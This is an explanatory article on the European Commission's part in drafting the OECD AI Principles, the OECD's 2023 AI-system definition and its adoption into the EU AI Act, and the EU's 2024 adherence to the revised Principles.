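# The European Commission's digital department, the OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

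## The Commission's place at the OECD and the drafting of the 2019 AI Principles

The OECD AI Principles are ten short provisions on how organisations should build and run artificial intelligence (AI) and how governments should promote and steer it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, adopted them in May 2019 as the core of its non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which it considers the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), took part in the drafting although the EU is not an OECD member. The Commission continued to work with the OECD as that organisation rewrote its definition of an AI system in November 2023, revised the Principles in May 2024, and formed a single partnership in July 2024 with the Global Partnership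 on AI, a grouping of governments launched in 2020.

The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT, or DG CNECT in some documents) handles digital policy within the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page, the department funds and regulates digital technologies and enforces EU rules on online platforms, digital markets and AI. According to ZEW's *Kilian Gross CV*, a biography of the head of one of the department's units, that unit drafted the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI and then the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. The department also houses the EU's AI Office. In CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, an interview at a Washington think tank, Sioli said the office's tasks include implementing the AI Act and international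 engagement.

### A participant without a vote

The OECD dates from 1961, when it replaced the body that had managed Marshall Plan aid to Europe. Governments use it to compare policies, gather statistics and agree on common standards. It had 36 member countries in 2019 and has 38 now. Of these, 22 are EU states, according to *Relations with OECD and UNESCO*, a page by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

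An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, unlike a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain from it. In the 2020 edition of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD stated in a note that practice gives Recommendations "great moral force" and that Adherents, the parties that have signed up, are expected to do their utmost to implement them in full. Members that do not intend to do so usually abstain, though no rule obliges them to. The OECD has since softened the note, which now refers to a "political commitment" and to Adherents doing their best. Follow-up consists of reporting, with no court or penalty to enforce implementation. In 2019 the OECD Council, the governments' decision-making body, told its digital committee to monitor implementation and report back within five years.

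The EU's place at the OECD rests on Supplementary Protocol No. 1 to the OECD Convention, which the founding governments signed on 14 December 1960 (OECD, 1960). Under the protocol, the European treaties determine who represents the European Communities, the EU's forerunners, at the OECD, and the executives of the three Communities that existed then "shall take part in the work" of the organisation. Today's Commission is the successor to those three executives.

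This brief wording does not specify what taking part includes. According to a summary endorsed by the OECD's legal directorate, the Commission's representative has "almost the same rights as Member countries". The representative may speak at any point, whereas observers often have to wait until the end of a session, and may propose text, suggest changes and join fully in preparing legal acts. The representative may also stand for election to the bureau of a subsidiary body, the small group of chair and vice-chairs that steers it. The Commission uses this right. *Tatjana Evas*, a speaker profile from the legal publisher Lexxion, lists Evas, a Commission official, as vice-chair of the Working Party on AI Governance, the standing body of government delegates that the OECD created in 2022.

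The Commission cannot vote at the OECD, and it has no official part in the Council's adoption of legal acts. The EEAS mentions only the lack of a vote when it describes the EU as a "full participant" on an equal footing with members. For the AI Principles, having no part in adoption matters at least as much. The Commission could do almost anything a member could in committee, where delegates settle the wording, but it had no official role when the Council adopted the text. Adoption alone therefore did not make the EU a party to the Principles, and the EU would have had to adhere separately.

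The Commission has more influence at the OECD than the legal rules give it. EU money makes up a third of the OECD's voluntary funding, according to the EEAS, and most OECD members are EU states. This does not give the Commission a vote, since national governments cast their own.

### From an expert group to the Council

The OECD took up AI after a G7 meeting in 2016, when Japan encouraged it to analyse the subject and hold events. Karine Perset, an OECD official working on AI policy, gave this account in November 2019 at a United Nations conference on internet policy (Internet Governance Forum, *IGF 2019*, 2019, captioned transcript). A foresight forum followed in 2016 and a large conference in Paris in 2017, and these led to broad agreement that governments needed high-level principles.

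In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy (since renamed the Digital Policy Committee) agreed to form an expert group to scope AI principles, with a draft Recommendation to follow in 2019. The Commission had no AI law in view at the time, so the later AI Act cannot explain what its officials wanted from the OECD in 2018. Agence Europe's *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs* reports that on 16 May 2018 Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, told members of the European Parliament that his department planned no AI legislation before the Commission's term ended in autumn 2019. The Commission had published an AI strategy three weeks earlier and was planning ethics guidelines.

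The OECD called the expert group AIGO, an abbreviation it later reused for the Working Party on AI Governance. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the parent committee, led it. The group met four times:

- in Paris in September 2018;
- in Paris again in November 2018;
- at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019;
- in Dubai in February 2019, during the World Government Summit.

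One subgroup examined what AI is, and another examined the lifecycle of an AI system from design to retirement. *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, which the OECD published in November 2019, presents the results of both.

The experts' final document went to the digital committee, where government delegates drafted the Recommendation itself and consulted other OECD bodies. At a special session on 14-15 March 2019, the committee approved the text and agreed to send it to the Council, which adopted it on 22 May, the first day of its annual ministerial meeting.

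The Commission had two chances to shape the wording, first among the experts and then in the committee. The OECD lists 55 participants in the expert group, two of them from the Commission: Irina Orssich, a political analyst, and Jean-Yves Roger, a policy officer. Neither chaired the group or moderated a subgroup. Twelve participants came from the delegations of eleven EU member states, including the United Kingdom, which had not yet left. One of them, the Slovenian researcher Marko Grobelnik, co-moderated the subgroup on what AI is. The OECD's published history of the committee stage does not identify any delegation or amendment, so it does not show what the Commission proposed there.

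The participants' list gives no department for either Commission official. Orssich worked for DG CONNECT. ITIF's *Irina Orssich*, a profile by another Washington think tank, describes her as the senior officer coordinating AI policies there. The text must date back to 2018, because it treats the coordinated plan on AI that the Commission and the member states agreed that year as unfinished. OECD's *Irina Orssich* profile shows that she has stayed in the field, as DG CONNECT's head of sector for AI policy and a member of two OECD expert groups. Roger's department remains unidentified, so DG CONNECT had at least one of the two seats and possibly both.

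### Ten provisions and seven requirements

Five of the ten Principles concern the values that AI should serve. They apply to everyone with a stake in AI, and above all to "AI actors", the people and organisations active in a system's lifecycle. AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness. They should disclose enough about their systems for people to know when they are dealing with one and to challenge the outcome. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, and AI actors should be accountable for the systems' proper functioning.

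The other five are recommendations that governments invest in AI research and development, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, shape policy to help bring trustworthy systems into use, prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and co-operate internationally. The Recommendation also defined an "AI system", and the OECD replaced the wording in 2023.

While the OECD's experts were meeting, the Commission's own advisory group, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, was drafting non-binding ethics guidelines. The group released a first draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, six weeks before the OECD ministers met. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises the guidelines, under which trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust and meets seven requirements, with an assessment list for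 checking them in practice. The Commission welcomed the seven requirements the same day in its policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reported that the Commission also gave itself a year to see whether companies would follow them or whether it had to regulate.

| Requirement in the April 2019 guidelines | Nearest OECD principle of May 2019 | Main difference |
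|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human-centred values and fairness | The OECD has no separate principle; "capacity for human determination" is one example of a safeguard |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | The guidelines add a fallback plan, accuracy and reproducibility; the OECD adds risk management at each phase |
| Privacy and data governance | Human-centred values and fairness; robustness, security and safety | At the OECD privacy is one item in a list of values and one in a list of risks |
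| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | The OECD puts the means to challenge an outcome here and traceability under robustness |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Human-centred values and fairness | The guidelines add accessibility for people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | The OECD puts growth first; the guidelines include future generations and other living beings |
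| Accountability | Accountability | The OECD has one general sentence; the guidelines call for auditability and redress |

Each of the guidelines' seven requirements has some counterpart in the OECD Principles, and the headings on robustness, transparency and accountability are nearly the same. The two texts differ mostly in the prominence they give each topic. Human oversight and privacy have their own headings in the guidelines but are subordinate items in the OECD text, which gives economic growth more prominence by including it in a principle. The guidelines address those who build and use AI systems, so they have no equivalent of the OECD's five recommendations to governments.

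### How much the likeness proves

The dates limit how far the table can be read as evidence that the Commission carried its ethics into the OECD text. The OECD committee approved its draft in mid-March 2019, more than three weeks before the finished guidelines appeared. Any borrowing must have come from the December draft of the guidelines, which was public before the OECD experts held their last two meetings, or from people with inside knowledge of both texts.

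Some people took part in both the Commission's and the OECD's work on AI. Nozha Boujemaa, a research director at the French computing institute Inria, was a vice-chair of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group and co-moderated the OECD subgroup on the AI lifecycle as an invited expert. Robert Kroplewski, also a member of the Commission's group, represented Poland's digital minister at the OECD. Neither represented the Commission there. Their double membership makes it very likely that the two groups exchanged ideas, but it doesn't show which group influenced the other. Katarzyna Gorgol, an adviser at the EU's delegation to the United Nations, said at the Internet Governance Forum that Commission experts had taken part in the OECD's work and that the OECD had been invited to take part in the Commission's.

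Both groups also drew on the same earlier proposals. Japan had put a list of eight principles before the G7 in 2016, among them transparency, controllability, security, safety, privacy and accountability. At the same forum Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, invited the audience to compare that list with the OECD's final text. Civil-society groups had contributed their own Universal Guidelines for AI, which include a right to "human determination". The OECD's 2019 text uses the same term, whereas the Commission's experts wrote of "human agency and oversight".

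The direct claims of influence come from the EU's side. In its white paper of February 2020, the European Commission wrote that the EU "was closely involved in developing the OECD's ethical principles for AI", and offered this as an example of the EU's influence on international discussions. Gorgol went a little further and called the EU's priorities "well reflected" in the Recommendation. She grouped those priorities as investment, ethical and legal frameworks, and the transformation of society and labour markets, and all three appear among the ten Principles. But almost any government's AI strategy of the period would have fitted the same headings, and neither statement points to a passage that the Commission wrote or changed. The two seats and the rights in committee are good evidence that the Commission was closely involved, but not that it wrote particular provisions. The similarity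 between the EU's priorities and the Principles shows only that the Commission could support the OECD text without retreating from anything its own experts had recommended.

### Backing without adherence

Forty-two countries signed up to the Principles in May 2019: the 36 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The EU was not among the signatories, but the OECD announced in its press release that the Principles "have the backing of the European Commission" and mentioned the Commission's expert group and its guidelines. The robotics and AI news site AIhub reprinted the release as *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

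Not all EU states signed either. Agence Europe noted at the time that Bulgaria, Cyprus and Croatia were absent. None of the three belonged to the OECD, so the Council's act did not cover them, and unlike Romania they had not adhered as non-members. Malta was also missing, which left 24 of the then 28 member states as Adherents in May 2019. Malta had joined by the time of the OECD's 2020 edition, which lists Adherents in columns for OECD members, non-members and "Other", the last of which was empty.

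"Backing" was therefore a political endorsement, reported by the OECD itself. It meant that the Commission, which had helped with the drafting and had just welcomed similar guidelines for the EU, approved of the outcome. It did not place the EU under the expectation of best efforts that applies to Adherents. In practice the difference was smaller than it sounds. In June 2019, within weeks of the EU staying off the list of Adherents, the G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation. The EU is a G20 member in its own right, so it endorsed the substance there. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who had led the G20 talks, called the two sets "identical".

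The Commission and the OECD continued to cooperate after the Recommendation was adopted in 2019. The OECD announced a new partnership with the Commission in February 2020, when it opened its AI Policy Observatory, an online collection of data and national policies, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI policy observatory and announces co-operation with EU*. By January 2024 the observatory's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. An OECD report to ministers, in a copy from the Austrian Federal Chancellery, attributes 850 of them to "the 46 Adherents to the Recommendation and the European Union". Almost five years after the adoption, the EU was reporting its AI policies alongside the Adherents but had not become an Adherent itself.

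## How the OECD definition of an AI system entered the AI Act

While the EU stayed off the list of Adherents, the Commission was drafting the AI Act, which needed its own definition of an AI system. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 borrowed part of the OECD's 2019 wording. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the EU Council), where member states' ministers sit, then each adopted a position and negotiated the final text with the Commission. The OECD rewrote its definition in November 2023, during those negotiations, and the negotiators put the new wording into the Act almost unchanged.

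### Six versions in five years

The Commission's proposal defined an AI system partly by how developers had built it. The EU Council working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) reproduces the definition, which covered software made with techniques listed in Annex I. These included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and a broad group of statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission wanted the power to update the list through delegated acts, which are binding rules it can adopt without a full new law.

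In December 2022, the member states narrowed the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, as Pingen reports in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). This dropped the statistical group of techniques. Parliament removed the list of techniques in June 2023. The National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* described Parliament's definition as aligned with the OECD's.

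| Text and date | Objectives | What the system is or does | Outputs | Environments | Autonomy and adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, 22 May 2019 | "human-defined" | Machine-based system that makes outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "real or virtual" | "varying levels of autonomy", in a second sentence |
| Commission proposal, 21 April 2021 | "human-defined" | Software built with techniques from Annex I | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | Those the system interacts with | Autonomy only in a recital |
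| EU Council position, 6 December 2022 | "a given set" | System that "infers how to achieve" its objectives with two families of techniques | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | Those the system interacts with | "elements of autonomy" |
| Parliament position, 14 June 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Machine-based system that generates outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "physical or virtual" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
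| OECD revision, 8 November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Machine-based system that infers from input how to generate outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | "physical or virtual" | Both, in a second sentence |
| AI Act, Article 3(1), published 12 July 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | As in the OECD revision | As in the OECD revision | "physical or virtual" | Both, in the main sentence |

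### What the OECD changed in November 2023

The OECD's digital committee and its Working Party on AI Governance approved the new definition in a joint session on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November. The OECD briefly lists its reasons for the update in the background note to the Recommendation and gives examples in a longer post.

Under the 2019 wording, humans defined a system's objectives. The new wording allows for "explicit or implicit" objectives, because developers do not always program them directly. A self-driving system may contain traffic rules but no representation of their purpose, which is to protect lives. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. *What is AI?*, an OECD post on the definition, maintains that even implicit objectives can always be traced back to a human who started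 the system's development.

The OECD also added that a system "infers, from the input it receives", how to generate its outputs. An image-recognition program, for example, receives pixels, passes them through a neural network and computes a label. In its explanatory memorandum, published on 5 March 2024, the OECD (2024) also applies "infer" to the earlier stage when developers derive a model from data. This wider meaning matters for simple statistical systems, because using them may involve only arithmetic.

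Adding "content" to the outputs made it clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI. In the OECD's view, this did not widen the definition, since text, images and video are technically a subset of predictions, recommendations or decisions. The OECD also replaced "real" with "physical", because contrasting "real" with "virtual" implied that virtual environments are not real, and because the new word matched "other international processes".

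The last change concerned adaptiveness, the ability of some systems to keep changing after deployment, as speech recognition does when it adjusts to its user's voice. The OECD rewrote the sentence on autonomy at the same time. Readers could take "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" to mean that a single system's autonomy varies, but the OECD meant that some systems are more autonomous than others.

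The OECD could have left these changes to the full review of the Recommendation due in 2024, which it was already preparing, but its members chose to update the definition first. The post gives technical accuracy as one reason and alignment with regulatory processes "including in the European Union and Japan" as a strategic reason. It carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily official, and the background note mentions only a "window of opportunity". The strategic motive is still easy to believe, because if the EU had passed its law with a different definition, 22 OECD members would have had one definition in their binding law and another in their voluntary principles. Immediately after the update, CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported an expectation that the new wording would enter the EU's rules.

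### Which way the wording travelled

"Content", "infers", "explicit or implicit" and "physical" had all appeared in EU drafts before the OECD adopted them. The Commission used "content" in 2021, in both the article and its recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law). The recital also mentioned environments in a "physical or digital dimension". The EU Council's draft of December 2022 used "infers". The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2023), which two of its committees issued on 22 May, included "explicit or implicit objectives". Only "adaptiveness" was missing from the EU definitions, though Parliament's committees had proposed a recital about systems that "can evolve after deployment".

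These dates suggest that the OECD borrowed from the EU, but the history of the word "infers" suggests the reverse. *International definitions of AI*, a comparison of legal texts, quotes a US definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The first sentence of the US definition follows the OECD's 2019 definition nearly word for word. The US definition then describes how AI systems take "machine and human-based inputs", turn them into models, and "use model inference to formulate options for information or action". The EU Council's 2022 draft has a similar phrase about machine and human-provided inputs just before "infers".

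The US Congress almost certainly took these steps from the 2018-2019 expert group, whose common understanding of an AI system appears in *Scoping the OECD AI principles*. If so, the idea of inference began at the OECD, was left out of the short 2019 definition, reappeared in the EU Council's draft and returned to the OECD in 2023.

The source of Parliament's wording is harder to identify. The committees wanted a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations", but their draft used the terms "explicit or implicit" and "physical", which were not in the OECD definition then in force. They also treated content as "a form of prediction", and the OECD gave much the same unusual explanation some months later. The two groups are unlikely to have arrived at this independently. Either Parliament's negotiators knew what the OECD was considering, or the OECD's drafters had read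 Parliament's text closely.

The order of publication cannot settle which body copied the other, because the Commission and 22 EU governments discuss OECD drafts before publication, and an official could carry a phrase from an unpublished OECD draft into an EU one. In a similar case, the recital on the definition in the final Act and the OECD's explanatory memorandum both extend inference to the building of a model. EU governments approved the Act's text in February 2024, a month before the memorandum came out, but that does not prove that the OECD copied the EU.

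"Content" is the word in the OECD's definition most likely to have come from the Commission, which used it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when the OECD's definition did not include it. But adding it was an obvious step once generative AI had become prominent, and the OECD's published history does not attribute any of the changes to a delegation. The EU's final borrowing from the OECD is much clearer. The OECD combined the scattered terms into one sentence, which the EU's negotiators adopted.

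### The two final texts compared

Article 3(1) of the AI Act shares 29 consecutive words with the OECD's revised definition, from "for explicit or implicit objectives" to "physical or virtual environments". Both definitions also open with "a machine-based system that". Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) reproduces the Article 3(1) text from the EU's Official Journal.

The two definitions differ in how they treat autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD covers both in a separate second sentence, which says that different systems "vary in their levels" of each. That sentence describes AI systems in general and does not set a condition that a particular system must meet. The Act puts autonomy in its main sentence, which defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This phrase comes from the OECD's 2019 definition. Parliament had taken it up, but the OECD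 dropped it in 2023 because it could be misread. In the Act's main sentence the phrase works as a condition, so a system with no independence from human involvement would fall outside the law.

Adaptiveness is optional under the Act's definition, which covers a system that "may exhibit" it. A chatbot whose model stays fixed after release is therefore still an AI system. Without the word "may", a company could have avoided the Act by keeping its model fixed after sale.

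The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, kept closer to the OECD's definition. Its convention on AI, which the Commission negotiated for the EU and which opened for signature in September 2024, defines an AI system in two sentences, as the OECD does. The definition in the Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, a glossary of technical terms, matches the OECD's main sentence except that outputs "may influence" environments rather than "can influence" them.

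### When a definition decides who must comply

Because the OECD's principles are voluntary, a broad definition of AI has few consequences. The developer of a program that falls within the definition should heed the five general principles for AI actors, but no authority will impose a penalty for ignoring them. The OECD could therefore accept that no clear line separates AI from other software. It intended the definition to include both simple and complex systems, and advised that people applying it in a specific context might need "additional criteria" to narrow it.

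Apart from separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's obligations depend on whether a product is an AI system. Most of the heavier duties apply only to prohibited, high-risk or certain other uses, but since 2 February 2025 providers and deployers of all AI systems have had to see to the AI literacy of their staff. Companies need to know whether they have an AI system before they can work out which duties apply, so the vagueness that helped governments agree on a definition at the OECD creates a legal risk for companies.

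The EU's lawmakers added their extra criteria in recital 12, which guides interpretation but creates no obligation of its own. According to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the definition should follow the work of international organisations, but should also distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and exclude systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The key characteristic is the capability to infer, which includes deriving models or algorithms from data and must go beyond "basic data processing". The OECD's definition has no such exclusion, so the two definitions can cover different programs even though their wording is nearly identical.

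### A credit score and a chatbot

Suppose a bank wants to estimate whether loan applicants will repay. It fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to its past loans. If *p* is the probability of default, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × income + *b*₂ × debt.

The computer calculates the three *b* values that best fit the old loans. For each new applicant, it puts income and debt into the formula and returns a probability. The bank also runs a customer-service chatbot on a large language model.

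Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, both the bank's regression and the chatbot were AI systems. The regression was software built with a statistical approach from Annex I, and it produced predictions for an objective the bank had defined. The chatbot used machine learning to produce content, but its objectives were harder to describe as "human-defined" because it had learned many of them from training text.

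The regression and the chatbot also meet the OECD's 2023 definition. The regression has an explicit objective, and the computer derives the model from data, which counts as inference in the memorandum's wider sense. The OECD gives "simple classifiers" as examples of systems with explicit objectives. The revision removed the difficulty over the chatbot's objectives and added its type of output to the definition.

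The chatbot is plainly an AI system under the 2024 Act as well. The regression probably is too, on Article 3(1) alone, because it produces scores without human intervention and the computer learned its formula from data. Recital 12 supports that reading by mentioning approaches that learn from data, but undermines it by excluding basic data processing. The case would be easier if the bank's staff had written the scorecard by hand, adding points for income and subtracting them for debt, because Recital 12 excludes rules that only humans have defined. The OECD's definition arguably still covers such a scorecard, because the OECD counts rules supplied by people as input.

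The answer matters to the bank because the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and imposes duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission could no longer settle such cases by amending a list, because the final Act has no Annex I list of techniques. Lawmakers asked it for guidelines instead. The Commission approved the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and adopted the final version on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, unlike the delegated acts the Commission had wanted in 2021.

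The February guidelines divide Article 3(1) into seven elements and treat adaptiveness as optional. They exclude some systems that infer only in a limited way, including those that improve or approximate established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission accepted that such models infer, but considered that they do not go beyond basic data processing, and it took many years of established use as one sign of this. It also excluded simple predictions that a basic statistical rule can match, such as a forecast from an average of past prices.

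The bank can now argue that its regression is outside the Act, but that argument may fail. The passage concerns mathematical optimisation, and the Commission did not say whether it also covers a regression that scores people for loans. A broad reading would fit poorly with the rest of the law, because banks have long used logistic regression for credit scoring and the exclusion could exempt many of the systems that lawmakers classed as high-risk. Under recital 12, it is also central whether a computer learned from data, and the age of a method is a poor guide to that. These doubts do not apply to the chatbot.

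The law firm Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* criticises the guidelines more generally, for lacking the practical "grip" that organisations need to assess their own position with certainty. It adds that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that relies on an exclusion therefore risks a court disagreeing.

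Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #23* takes a more favourable view. The Commission rejected a mechanical checklist and asked for an analysis of each system's architecture and function, which Freshfields believes answers companies' fear that the Act would catch old automated systems by accident. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* notes that the guidelines can also be revised as new cases arise. Both points have some merit, but they help a regulator more than the bank, which must decide about its credit score before any revision or judgment.

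Lawmakers kept the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes the definition of a "safety component" in Article 3, which narrows the high-risk category for some products, and adds definitions of two classes of smaller company. It also softens the literacy duty, so that providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The OECD has kept its 2023 definition too, and the two texts still share the same 29 words.

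## The 2024 revision of the Principles and the EU's formal adherence

The November 2023 update changed the definition of an AI system but left the ten Principles unchanged. OECD ministers adopted new wording for the Principles on 3 May 2024. The EU, which had backed the 2019 text without formally adhering to it, became an Adherent to the revised one.

### The five-year review

In 2019 the OECD Council had called for a review within five years, and much of the material for it already existed. Since 2020 the OECD has asked national contact points twice a year to report their AI policies, and its committee had approved stocktaking reports in 2021 and 2023. To fill the gaps, the OECD sent delegates on the Working Party on AI Governance a questionnaire in December 2023, asking what made the Principles hard to apply, whether they were still relevant and how governments had publicised them at home.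 The questionnaire also included questions about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, taken from an earlier survey of G7 governments.

In its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 24 April, the OECD (2024) found the text "fit for purpose overall". Of the 46 Adherents, 41 had a national AI strategy, and several, including Korea and Italy, had drawn on the Principles in writing theirs. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because governments reported their own policies, and a government can repeat a principle in its strategy without changing how anyone builds or uses AI. It was easier to argue for updating the text, which was finished more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Governments now worried about convincing synthetic content and about people using AI systems for purposes their makers had not intended.

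The Digital Policy Committee approved the revised text on 4 April 2024, and it went to the ministers four weeks later.

### What the ministers changed

The table compares the 2019 wording with the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Subject | 2019 text | May 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | No provision | AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI"; mechanisms should protect information integrity where technically feasible; both with respect for freedom of expression |
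| Misuse | Systems should work properly under "foreseeable use or misuse" | Keeps this and adds safeguards against uses outside the intended purpose and against misuse, intentional or not |
| Human control | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight"; people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm |
| Risk management | Under robustness, security and safety | Under accountability, with co-operation between AI actors, suppliers and users |
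| Environment | "protecting natural environments" | Keeps this and adds "environmental sustainability" as a goal |
| Rules in different countries | No provision on interoperable rules | Governments should co-operate to make their rules interoperable |

Information integrity means, roughly, that people can still obtain accurate information from a range of sources. The OECD added it because of generative AI. The OECD linked the clause on overriding systems to the debate about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

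The OECD moved traceability and risk management out from under the robustness heading because it had concluded that they apply to all five values-based principles. It also expanded the passage on risk management, which now includes labour rights and intellectual property among the things at risk. The environmental change is smaller. It reflects concern about the energy and water that AI computing consumes, and the OECD interprets the principle as support for energy-efficient designs.

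The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post about the update, describes the aim of interoperability as regulations that "may be different but not conflicting". This suits the EU, which had nearly finished its own law and benefits if other countries' rules are compatible with it. However, the same provision also calls for governments to use "outcome-based approaches" that leave flexibility, and a law as detailed as the AI Act fits less well with that.

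One change may have weakened the text. Under the 2019 version, people harmed by an AI system's outcome were to receive plain information about the factors and logic behind it, so that they could challenge it. Under the 2024 version, this information also covers data sources, but AI actors should provide it only "where feasible and useful". They should still give harmed people enough information to challenge the outcome, but it no longer has to be plain. The OECD presents the change as a clarification.

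### The new wording beside the AI Act

The provision on overriding AI systems has a close counterpart in Article 14 of the AI Act. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and can halt the system, for instance with a stop button. A separate article on corrective action covers repair and withdrawal. The OECD asks for such mechanisms in all AI systems, but only "as appropriate". The Commission had proposed the EU duty in April 2021, three years before the OECD revision, so the OECD's delegates could have taken the idea from there. The summit in the United Kingdom is an equally good explanation, and the OECD mentions only the summit.

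A smaller change in the same area replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", the exact name of the first of seven requirements in the 2019 ethics guidelines by the Commission's expert group. This is the clearest trace of EU work in the wording of the revised Principles, but the phrase had been public for five years and any delegation could have suggested it.

On risk management, the OECD came first. In 2019 it asked for systematic risk management at each phase of the lifecycle "on a continuous basis", almost two years before the Commission proposed the Act. Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously throughout the lifecycle, including the risk of foreseeable misuse. The similarity therefore cannot show that the EU influenced the OECD here. The OECD's text may have influenced the Act, but managing risk over a product's life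 was a familiar idea well before anyone applied it to AI.

Both the Act and the OECD Principles address information integrity, but the Act is more specific. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark its output as artificial and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The Principles specify no technique and have a wider goal, which marking alone would not achieve because a label shows that an image is synthetic but not whether it is misleading.

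The OECD cited the AI Act among its reasons for one amendment, which added privacy to the heading of the second principle. The text under that heading already mentioned privacy. The OECD said the change matched the priorities of OECD and G7 members and of the EU "in the proposed EU AI Act", and it also pointed to a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST.

### Ten days in April

The Commission had less than a month between the committee's approval and the ministerial meeting to get the member states' consent to adherence. On 19 April it sent the EU Council an information note with the revised Recommendation attached. The Commission said it intended to declare the EU's adherence when the ministers adopted the text, provided the EU Council approved.

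The Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the next steps. On 23 April the Commission presented the background to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, a group of national officials. The officials examined the text and expressed no reservations about its substance or the procedure. The EU Council's secretariat then asked the Permanent Representatives Committee, in which member states' envoys prepare ministers' decisions, to recommend approval on the condition that the OECD Secretariat accepted a declaration that the Commission would issue on behalf of the Union after the adoption.

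The envoys approved the request on 26 April. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2024) lists it among the items they did not discuss. The Council of the European Union's *List of 'A' Items* (2024) then included it as item 9 under non-legislative activities. Ministers approve "A" items without debate, and any formation of the EU Council can approve them, whatever the subject. The agriculture and fisheries ministers approved the EU's adherence in Luxembourg on 29 April. According to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2024), they adopted the whole list, and the annexed statements by the EU Council concern another item.

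National officials in Brussels had the papers for two working days and raised no objection. Most of their governments already knew the text, since 22 of the 27 had dealt with it as OECD members. The speed suggests that nobody saw adherence as controversial or burdensome.

The OECD's figures confirm that the declaration followed. Before the ministerial meeting, the OECD counted 46 Adherents "and the European Union", and afterwards, in its post on the update, it counted 47 jurisdictions "including the European Union".

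### What adherence changed

In early 2025, when the Commission wanted the EU to join an older Recommendation on competition and trade, it explained what adherence means. *EU's adherence to OECD Council Recommendations in the area of Competition Policy* (2025), a Council of the European Union document that reproduces the Commission's note, describes adherence as a political commitment to the principles, not as certification that the Adherent has implemented them.

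Since 2024, the OECD has expected the EU itself to do its best to follow the AI Principles. The five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and worker training, now apply to the EU as well as its member states. Adherence did not give the EU a vote at the OECD or impose new legal duties on companies. The EU had little to change because its nearly complete AI Act was stricter than the Principles on most of the same subjects.

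Three EU member states, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, had still not adhered to the Principles at the end of 2023. The OECD added only one to its count of Adherents when the EU joined, so it did not treat the three as Adherents through their EU membership.

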